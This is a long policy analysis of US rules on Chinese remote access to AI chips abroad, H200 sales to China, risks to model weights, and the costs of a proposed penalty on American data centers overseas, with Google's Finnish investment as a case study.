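"A large amount" means chips with a combined score of more than 12 million for total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 16,000, while a B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold is therefore around 750 H200s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's planned Indonesian lease would total at least 18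 times. The Oracle lease would total more than 100 times the threshold if its chips are at least as fast as H200s.

At the 40% speed assumed above, 330 B200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company below the limit can run a service or adjust an existing model, but it can't train a leading one. It might try to get around the limit by renting 300 chips in each of twenty places. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. The rule wouldn't add together separate sites, and a company could easily answer users' requests from them, but training a model across them isn't practical.

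Another exemption, for commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops and social media companies use, looks harder to police. The bureau exempted these systems because it considers them less of a threat. ByteDance runs one of the largest in the world, for TikTok. A B200 that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the company renting it out may have no good way of telling which it is doing.

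The second part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to be stops on the way to China. The bureau can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if someone files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this license, so Oracle would still need permission to rent a large number of chips to Tencent in Malaysia.

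One weakness of the rule is that it depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and a tenant can hide its ownership behind a shell company. The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce express authority over cloud access, but the Senate has not acted. The bureau instead regulated the chips and what companies do with them. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about earlier data center deals "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

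### Selling China the older chips

While closing off rentals, the administration lets American companies sell some AI chips directly to China, on the principle that China should get only older technology. Trump announced the policy on Truth Social in December 2025. He had considered allowing a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, but settled on the previous generation's H200, with a 25% charge for the government, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trump wrote in the announcement that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not "part of this deal".

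In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licenses for such chips with a review of each application on its merits. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that American customers have received. Buyers must also screen their users so that blacklisted companies cannot rent the chips from them.

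Janet Egan and James Sanders of the think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that half of the American total would be at most 850,000 H200s for China. They used an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers. The think tank IFP noted reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million by January, and compared that much computing power to that of an AI company the size of OpenAI. Actual deliveries may be much lower than either figure.

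The H200 is an older chip, released in 2024, and is a bit less than half as fast as a B200, but a buyer can make up much of the difference with more chips and more electricity. By the bureau's measure, 850,000 H200s have about 160 times the computing power of ByteDance's chips in Norway, and nearly four times that of the chips in Tencent's Oracle lease, if those are B200s.

The two policies fit together in one respect. A Chinese company that rents B200s or GB300s in Norway or Indonesia gets newer chips than it may buy, so the "older technology" principle would mean little if the rentals continued. But if the concern is how much American computing power China has in total, chip sales to China could matter more than any data center abroad. An American inspector could at least ask to visit a data center in Norway, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control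 Landscape* (2026) says it is very hard to verify what happens to chips inside China, where buyers can redirect them after import and shell companies can conceal who benefits.

### Stealing a model or seizing the building

"Take" could also mean literally stealing a model. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. A company that runs a model in a data center abroad has to keep a copy of the weights there, so each such site is another place where someone could steal them.

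A data center's location matters more when a thief needs physical access to the machines. A hacker who comes in over the internet can attack a server in Virginia about as easily as one in Malaysia. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, and many of them, such as stolen passwords, software flaws and bribed employees, would work in any country. But Chinese intelligence would probably find it easier to place a technician inside a data center in some countries than in Virginia, and the American company would have less say over background checks and police protection abroad. Newer Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted while it moves between parts of a server, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken similar protections.

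Unlike a thief, the host government can send in the police with a warrant, order local staff to cooperate, or take over the building. China would benefit only if that government sided with it against the United States, or if China controlled the territory. Neither is likely in a NATO country such as Finland. Seized chips would lose value quickly, because Nvidia would not repair or replace them and newer ones would overtake them within a few years. Stolen model weights are worse for the owner, who cannot get them back. There seems to be no public case of a government seizing an American AI data center on China's behalf.

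The Biden administration took the risk to model weights seriously enough to write an export control for them. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule sought, among other things, to close gaps in protection against the "cyber theft of model weights". Trump's officials never enforced it, and the rule of 16 November formally repealed most of it, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The officials had promised the repeal in May 2025, so the timing reveals little about their thinking. But the repeal removed the only export control written for weights, the most valuable thing in the data centers, four days before Trump warned that China would take those centers.

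### Winning the business

The remaining possibility is commercial. Countries that want data centers will find someone to build them, and Trump may have meant that they would turn to China. His comparison to the chip industry fits this reading best.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data center capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of the Asia-Pacific region has about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have 14, and Latin America has 2. The market outside the United States and China is therefore about 31 gigawatts, a little over half of US capacity, and American companies already own a good part of it.

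Chinese companies are trying to get more data centers abroad. In September 2025 Alibaba announced its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai. Tencent has been expanding in Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and Huawei runs cloud services from Saudi Arabia and Egypt. TikTok has announced a €1 billion data center in Finland. American and Chinese technology giants are both investing billions of dollars in Malaysia, according to *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times article in Portuguese translation.

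The New York Times also examined 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. It found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). That count groups ownership and customers together, although a Malaysian company with one Chinese tenant is not a Chinese company. American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such ties that build, supply or run data centers in the region. Trump's threat, as he worded it, would not affect any of that money, because the investors are not building the data centers themselves.

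If Trump meant the data center business, taxing American builders would work against his aim, because it would make their foreign competitors cheaper by comparison. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants fast payments will still need servers nearby after Google and Microsoft leave, and it will rent them from a local company, a European one such as Nscale, or a Chinese one.

China would not get "all of them", though. Chinese cloud companies need a license to buy Nvidia's advanced chips for their foreign sites, and China's own chipmakers produce far fewer than Nvidia. European, Gulf and local companies would probably gain first in the most demanding AI work. Alibaba and Huawei would have a better chance in ordinary cloud services, such as storage and payments, which don't need restricted chips.

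### What a ban would add

The rule applies to certain customers, wherever the data center is and whoever owns it, and it covers all three rentals with a known number of chips. Trump's threat applies to American builders, regardless of their customers. A ban on American construction abroad would affect only Oracle's rental, and might not affect that one if existing buildings were exempt. Nscale is British and could continue operating in Norway and Indonesia.

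Moving a data center to the United States would not by itself stop Chinese companies from renting its chips. A developer in Beijing can log in to a server in Texas as easily as to one in Malaysia. The bureau describes its new restriction as one on "overseas data centers", and export rules generally cover goods that leave the country or move around outside it. Renting the same chips in Texas to a Chinese company would therefore probably not require a license under this rule. Having the building within reach of American inspectors and courts would help, but Commerce would still need a rule about customers.

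A supporter of the ban could plausibly answer that the rule will let through some tenants it should stop, because tenants lie about who owns them, landlords don't look closely, and officials who decide case by case may approve deals they shouldn't. Megaspeed's history gives little reason for confidence in enforcement. But a tenant that can fool Oracle in Malaysia can try the same thing with a British or Malaysian landlord, who is harder for American courts to reach and has less to lose. The administration seems to have seen American ownership of foreign data centers as a safeguard on 16 November, when it exempted American companies from the chip licenses for the five high-risk countries, but Trump treated that ownership as the problem four days later.

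The remaining risk is physical access to the machines. If an American company never puts its best model in a foreign building, no local technician can copy it there and no foreign government can seize the machines running it. The rule on customers doesn't address this risk, while a ban would remove it for buildings not yet built. That is a real advantage, but it applies to only a small part of what Trump threatened to tax. A narrower rule could keep the most capable models out of foreign buildings, or set security standards for the sites that hold them, without restricting other data centers.

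## Whether keeping data centers at home would strengthen the United States

Trump's threat is based on the assumption that if American companies don't build a data center abroad, they will build it at home. Some would, but foreign sites provide electricity, land and construction workers that companies can't bring home. The companies would probably end up with less total computing power than if Trump had not intervened.

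### How computing power becomes AI progress

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, is the classic evidence that computing power matters. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over a very wide range, so companies could be fairly confident that a bigger training run would produce a better model.

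Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and both now describe a weaker link between computing power and capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing the training took, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since "most" allows for exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's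 Shortform*.

Tencent's Oracle lease alone would probably be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The largest American companies own many times as many chips, so they don't need a data center in Finland for a run of this size.

They still want more chips, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Part of the reason is that better algorithms come from experiments. To test a new training method, researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. If the method works, they repeat the test with larger models, because many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Most of the ideas fail, but testing them still uses chips.

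Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company that doubles its research computing power and keeps the same staff would progress about 37% faster, since 2^0.45 is roughly 1.37. With 10% more computing power, it would progress about 4% faster. But "labor" includes AI agents, which also run on chips. If agents did all the research, extra chips would increase both labor and computing power, and doubling the chips could double the pace. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are only rough estimates.

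Tadepalli was responding to a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli argues that AI's share drops below half if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power as they became more productive, which it had good reason to do. It's hard to say who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

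Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 models and estimated how much computing power was needed to develop them. About half would have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which weakens the case for trying to hold China back through chips alone. But the requirements of the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also discusses evidence that some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale, so a developer with few chips could know the method and gain little from it.

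Computing power is therefore still an advantage, but a modest change in the American total would make only a small difference in the race to build the best model. This weakens the case for forcing companies to keep data centers at home, and it also limits the damage a ban could do.

### Where the computing power is, and who owns it

The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from Epoch's figures that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average.

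The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China discloses so little. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

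Counts of data centers are a poor substitute for these estimates. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, while Bragg gives 4,000 in operation as of December 2025. A small server hall adds as much to either count as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Even a big Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

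Counting computing power by owner instead of location changes the figures, because a Google chip in Finland then counts as American rather than Finnish. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

There seems to be no published total for the computing power American companies own abroad, but the location figures give an upper limit. If 72% of the computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, 18% is everywhere else. Even if American companies owned all of that 18%, it would be only a quarter of the amount in the United States. The true fraction must be lower, since companies such as Nscale own some of it.

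Planned projects could change this. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on a site in Visakhapatnam, India, with about a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI and its partners are planning a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Europe is much further behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seem to have less computing power than one Amazon cluster in Indiana, which serves Anthropic.

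The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers rent their chips, and Tencent's lease from Oracle shows that a Chinese company can use American-owned ones. The leading developers also don't use most of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Google, Meta and others also develop leading models, but a great deal of AI computing power is used for ordinary commercial work, and moving it to the United States would not redirect it to research.

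The host country and the United States share legal control over an American-owned data center abroad. A Google data center in Finland is under the authority of Finnish police and European regulators. But Google is an American company, so under the CLOUD Act of 2018 an American court can order it to hand over data it stores abroad. American export rules also continue to apply to many of the chips after they leave the country. Washington has a good deal of power over such a site in ordinary times, but the host government would have more in a war or a serious diplomatic quarrel. Anyone who expects such a crisis has reason to care about location, even though ownership and use matter more to who gets the best model next year.

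### Would the projects come home?

A ban on data centers abroad would do the United States fairly little harm if chips are the scarcest input, because Google would install the chips it had meant for Finland in Ohio instead. If electricity is scarcer, the United States would lack the power to run them.

There is evidence for both power and chips as the main limit on expansion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. By May 2026 CNAS had concluded that chip production was limiting how fast companies could expand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains that demand had outrun many manufacturers' forecasts and that new factories take years to build. The main limit probably differs between companies and from month to month. But a ban would last for years, during which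 both chipmakers and power companies could expand.

#### Electricity

A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. To get that much from the grid, a company asks the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Often they can't, and the utility has to order transformers and build new lines. Someone also has to generate the electricity. Joseph Rand and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years for plants completed in 2008.

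The shortage has already appeared in the region with the most data centers. In December 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, held an auction to secure generating capacity for 2027 and 2028. The auction fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability target, mainly because of demand from data centers.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by building their own power plants, as Trump predicts they will. Elon Musk's company xAI got its first Colossus site running quickly with gas turbines. But by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading American manufacturer, had sold nearly all the large gas turbines it could make through 2028. A company that gave up a Finnish site to build in the United States would have to wait for turbines along with other buyers.

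Carnegie also says that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, which supports Trump's case. The United States has plenty of land and gas, and its companies build quickly. But Carnegie considers the lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit construction.

Electricity is also the input where China is furthest ahead. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States, though much of both totals was solar power, which on average produces far less than its maximum. China is weak in chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When American companies build abroad, they combine the chips that China lacks with electricity that the United States lacks, and a ban would cut them off from that electricity.

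#### Workers

Electricians and pipefitters are scarce too. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the American construction industry needed about 439,000 more workers in 2025. That number may be high, because the group represents employers, who benefit when governments worry about labor shortages. A Finnish project employs mostly people already in Europe, and very few of them could move to Texas if it were canceled, so the American replacement would have to compete for workers with other American data centers.

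#### Work that has to stay near customers

Data centers in the United States could not replace some of those abroad. India's central bank has required companies to store payment data inside the country since 2018, so they can't use a server in Virginia instead, however cheap it is. European law usually allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain conditions, but many European governments and banks prefer to keep it nearby.

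Distance itself is a smaller obstacle for AI than for payments. Light takes about 70 thousandths of a second to travel through fiber-optic cable from Virginia to Helsinki and back, and a real connection takes somewhat longer. A chatbot may need several seconds to write an answer, so its user would hardly notice the delay. Google could therefore serve many European AI customers from the United States.

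If American companies served their foreign customers from data centers at home, those customers would take up American capacity. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A gigawatt of capacity in Finland that serves Europeans leaves a gigawatt in Ohio free for other uses. If Google rebuilds the Finnish site in Ohio and serves the same Europeans from there, the United States gains a data center but no additional computing power for research.

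### An illustration with ten gigawatts

A simple calculation shows how these effects add up. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not a forecast. Suppose that:

- American companies plan F gigawatts of data centers abroad.
- If Washington stops them, they rebuild a share s at home.
- Without the ban, they would have rented a share r of the foreign capacity to Chinese companies.
- With the ban, Chinese companies build a share g to fill the gap.

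Define the American lead as the capacity that American companies use or rent to customers outside China, minus the capacity that Chinese companies use. Without the ban, the foreign projects add F(1 − r) to the American side and Fr to the Chinese side, so they increase the lead by F(1 − 2r). The r counts twice because a rented gigawatt is one the Americans don't have and the Chinese do. With the ban, the lead grows by F(s − g). The ban therefore changes the lead by

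F(s + 2r − 1 − g)

Take F = 10, s = 0.6, r = 0.05 and g = 0.1:

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| American side | 9.5 GW | 6 GW |
| Chinese side | 0.5 GW | 1 GW |
| Addition to the American lead | 9 GW | 5 GW |

The ban reduces the lead by 4 gigawatts. With the same r and g, American companies would have to rebuild everything at home to keep the lead unchanged. If they rebuilt only 60%, the ban would increase the lead only if they would otherwise have rented more than a quarter of their foreign capacity to Chinese companies.

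The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access makes that less likely. If the rule works well, r is close to zero with or without the ban, and the change in the lead is F(s − 1 − g). This can't be positive unless the ban somehow causes companies to build more at home than they had planned to build abroad. In the best case, where s = 1 and r = g = 0, the lead doesn't change. Supporters would then have to justify the ban by security or jobs, because the United States would have no more computing power than before.

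Of the 4 gigawatts lost, the American side loses only 3.5, from a total that includes about 56 gigawatts at home. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research computing power fell in proportion, progress would slow by 2% to 3%. The effect would be larger if AI agents did most of the research. For comparison, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the administration's own rule on H200 sales could let up to a million of those chips go to China. A million H200s would need roughly 1.4 gigawatts, more than Chinese companies get in either column of the table.

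The calculation also doesn't account for delay. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity being added doubles every nine months. If an American replacement opens 18 months later than the foreign site would have, companies will be adding capacity four times as fast, so the site will make up a much smaller share of new capacity.

A supporter of the ban could object that the formula counts a gigawatt in Finland as American. If only capacity on American soil counts, the ban changes the lead by F(s + r − g), a gain of 5.5 gigawatts with the same numbers. So most of the disagreement is about which capacity to count. Counting only American soil makes sense if the United States is likely to lose its foreign sites when it needs them most. It makes much less sense in a long commercial and scientific competition, where Google can use its Finnish chips every day.

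### Google's plan for Finland

On 9 September 2026, Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe (Evertiq, *Google to invest €13 billion in Finnish AI infrastructure*, 2026). The money will go to four data center sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*, adds that Google has arranged 629 megawatts of new wind power, a 94-megawatt battery and a 22-year agreement with the Loviisa nuclear plant.

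Google has run a data center in Hamina, on Finland's south coast, since 2011, in a former paper mill that it cools with seawater. In 2024 it bought land at Muhos and Kajaani, much farther north. Finland has cold air, which makes cooling cheap, and plenty of low-carbon electricity. It is also in the European Union, so European customers can keep their data under European law.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok are also investing a combined $30.2 billion or more in the country, according to *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026).

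Five days after the announcement, in a Truth Social post of 14 September, Trump wrote that he was unhappy with the plan and wanted Google to change its mind. He also called AI and data centers the most powerful economic engine in history, ahead of oil, gold, diamonds and the internet, as ServerNews reports. Kaleva's *Trump* (2026), an article from the Finnish news agency STT, called the post an unexpected turn for the large data centers that Google plans in northern Finland.

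Trump blamed American permits for Google's decision to build in Finland. Permits may have contributed, but the Finnish power and the European customers would be good reasons to build there even if American permits were easy to get. And if Trump is right about the permits, stopping the Finnish project would not by itself get Google a data center in the United States, because the same obstacle would remain.

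The project is also small compared with American data center capacity. An AI data center costs very roughly $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt including its chips, so €13 billion might pay for 0.3 or 0.4 gigawatts. If the sum covers only buildings and electrical equipment, it could pay for a gigawatt or more. Even then, the project would equal about 2% of the capacity already in the United States.

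In the formula, r is probably close to zero for Finland, since Google would now need a license to rent many advanced chips there to a Chinese company. The share s might be fairly high for AI work, which Google could do from the United States if it found enough electricity there. It might be low for services that European customers want in Europe. The share g is probably small. If Google left, European companies would be most likely to take over its sites and electricity, but ByteDance is already investing in Finland through TikTok, and Trump's threat would not apply to ByteDance. If r is zero, stopping the project could at best leave the American lead unchanged.

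A better security argument than the one Trump gave is that Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia and its internet traffic depends heavily on cables under the Baltic Sea. In November 2024 a cable between Finland and Germany broke, and investigators suspected the anchor of a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*. Such damage could slow or interrupt a Finnish data center's connection to its customers. But it would not give China the chips or the models, and Google could limit the harm by keeping copies of important data elsewhere.

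Neither Google nor the Finnish government appears to have backed down. Trump was still objecting to the project at his news conference in November. The next day the Finnish tabloid Ilta-Sanomat asked a professor how Trump's outburst would affect the project, according to Cedar News' *Professori arvioi* (2026). Google plans to spend the money in 2027 and 2028, so it still has time to change its mind before Trump works out what the tax would be.

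## The drive to build AI inside the United States

Before November 2026, the Trump administration tried to get AI built at home mainly by making construction easier. It offered companies federal land, money and quicker permits, and it asked them to pay for their own electricity so that voters would object less. Its chip tariffs most resemble Trump's threat because they penalize production abroad, but data centers in the United States have so far been exempt.

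### The permitting order of July 2025

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), one of the three executive orders that accompanied the AI Action Plan, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also add projects of their choice, so nearly any large AI data center could qualify.

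Factories that make parts for data centers, including chip plants, can also qualify. Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment can too. The order does not list wind or solar.

The order directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output in advance. It also directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer federal sites, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. President Biden had also offered federal land for AI, in an order that Trump revoked, but Biden wanted developers to supply clean power for their projects.

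The rest of the order deals mostly with environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's likely effects before they approve or fund it. The order asks for new "categorical exclusions", types of action that agencies can approve without a detailed study because they normally do little harm. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. A company could therefore borrow $4.9 billion from the government for a $10 billion data center without the loan itself triggering a NEPA review.

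But most American data centers stand on private land, where towns and counties control zoning and states regulate the utilities. The federal government can't use this order to overrule a county board that rejects a data center. Even finding the right office can be difficult. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency launched an online map showing which federal, state, tribal or local agency issues each environmental permit at a given location, according to an EPA news release (2026).

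The order still appears to be in force. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers in the week Trump signed it, but it is unclear how many projects the order has sped up since then.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

By early 2026 many voters blamed data centers for their electricity bills. In his State of the Union address in February, Trump announced a pledge under which technology companies would pay for the power they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) begins with the claim that American leadership depends on data centers "built here at home".

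EPA lists five commitments. The companies promise to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers;
- pay for the power lines and other upgrades they need;
- pay the rates they negotiate with utilities whether or not they use the electricity;
- hire and train local workers;
- help grid operators, for instance by making backup generators available during shortages.

The commitment to pay for unused electricity matters because a utility that builds a power plant for a data center recovers the cost over decades. Without the commitment, if the data center closes after eight years or never uses more than half the power, the utility will try to recover the rest of the cost from households.

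Trump declared on the same day that the pledge expressed national policy, but this did not make it enforceable (White House, *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION*, 2026). On 23 July he announced many more signers. *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) puts the number of companies at 187 or more, among them 27 developers of data centers and 55 utilities, and says that 23 governors joined them. The administration said the pledge now covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses (White House, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, 2026). The governors were all Republicans, and Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them (Guillén, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, 2026).

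Two of the new signers of Trump's pledge, Equinix and Digital Realty, also run data centers in many other countries. Four months after they signed, he threatened to tax companies like them.

Trump said in July that bills "will actually come down" because data centers would send surplus power to the grid. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts disagreed from the start. The consulting company ICF has forecast that monthly bills could rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 as demand grows. The pledge could limit the increase but can't easily prevent it. A data center that builds its own gas plant still competes with utilities for gas, turbines and transformers. It may also open before its plant does and draw on the existing supply until then.

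The pledge remains voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no set penalty. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told the Associated Press that some signers were opposing state bills that would force them to keep the same promises.

### The permitting law of December 2026

On 19 November, the day before Trump's threat, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill to speed up federal permits. Fourteen Democrats supported it, according to Henderson's *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) gives its name as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

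NEPA reviews often take five years or more, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press report. The new law tightens the deadlines and exempts projects in which the federal government has only a small part. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. The law also makes it harder for an administration to withdraw permits that it or a predecessor has issued, which Democrats wanted because Trump's officials had been obstructing wind and solar projects. It also gives federal regulators more power to approve large transmission lines, according to Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026).

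Little of the law is about AI, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to opening AI data centers. The law also makes the main promise of Trump's pledge a legal duty. Developers will have to pay for the generation and transmission that supply their sites, according to *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects* (Hürriyet Daily News).

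The law's effect will depend on how federal agencies write the detailed rules. Geman expects lobbying over what data centers must pay for grid services. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised close oversight. Business groups and many unions supported the law, while environmental groups mostly opposed it. Representative Jared Huffman, a senior House Democrat, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history.

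The law directly addresses Trump's complaint in September that American permits had driven Google to Finland. If he was right, faster permits should keep some projects in the United States without any tax. At the news conference where he made the threat, he praised the Senate's bill and said it would cause "tremendous amounts of new building". He did not say why he also needed to penalize building abroad, or why he couldn't wait to see how well the law worked. One possible reason is that the law will work slowly. Utilities need years to build a transmission line even after regulators approve it, and the law leaves zoning to local governments, though it offers them technical advice about data centers.

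### Tariffs and deals to bring back chipmaking

The administration has been using penalties for longer with chips than with data centers. Trump explained the idea in March, in remarks transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). He said earlier presidents could have told chip companies they were free to go to Taiwan but would pay a tariff of 100%, 200% or 300% to sell their products in the United States, and then "nobody would have ever left". In November he treated data centers in much the same way, saying companies "can" build abroad but must pay for it.

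The actual chip tariff is much milder. Since January 2026 the United States has charged 25% on certain advanced chips, with an exemption for those going into American data centers. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the administration had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with an exemption for companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Late in November the administration set out separate tariffs on countries it accuses of producing too much. These leave out chips because the chip tariff already applies (안, 2026, in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times).

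The administration exempted data centers from its chip tariff because the tariff would work against its effort to get them built in the United States. The country imports most of its AI chips, so a tariff that encourages domestic chip factories also makes American data centers more expensive. If imported chips account for half of the roughly $45 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity, a 25% tariff would add more than $5 billion, giving companies another reason to build in Finland.

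Officials have combined the tariffs with investment deals. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the American chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had funded under Biden.

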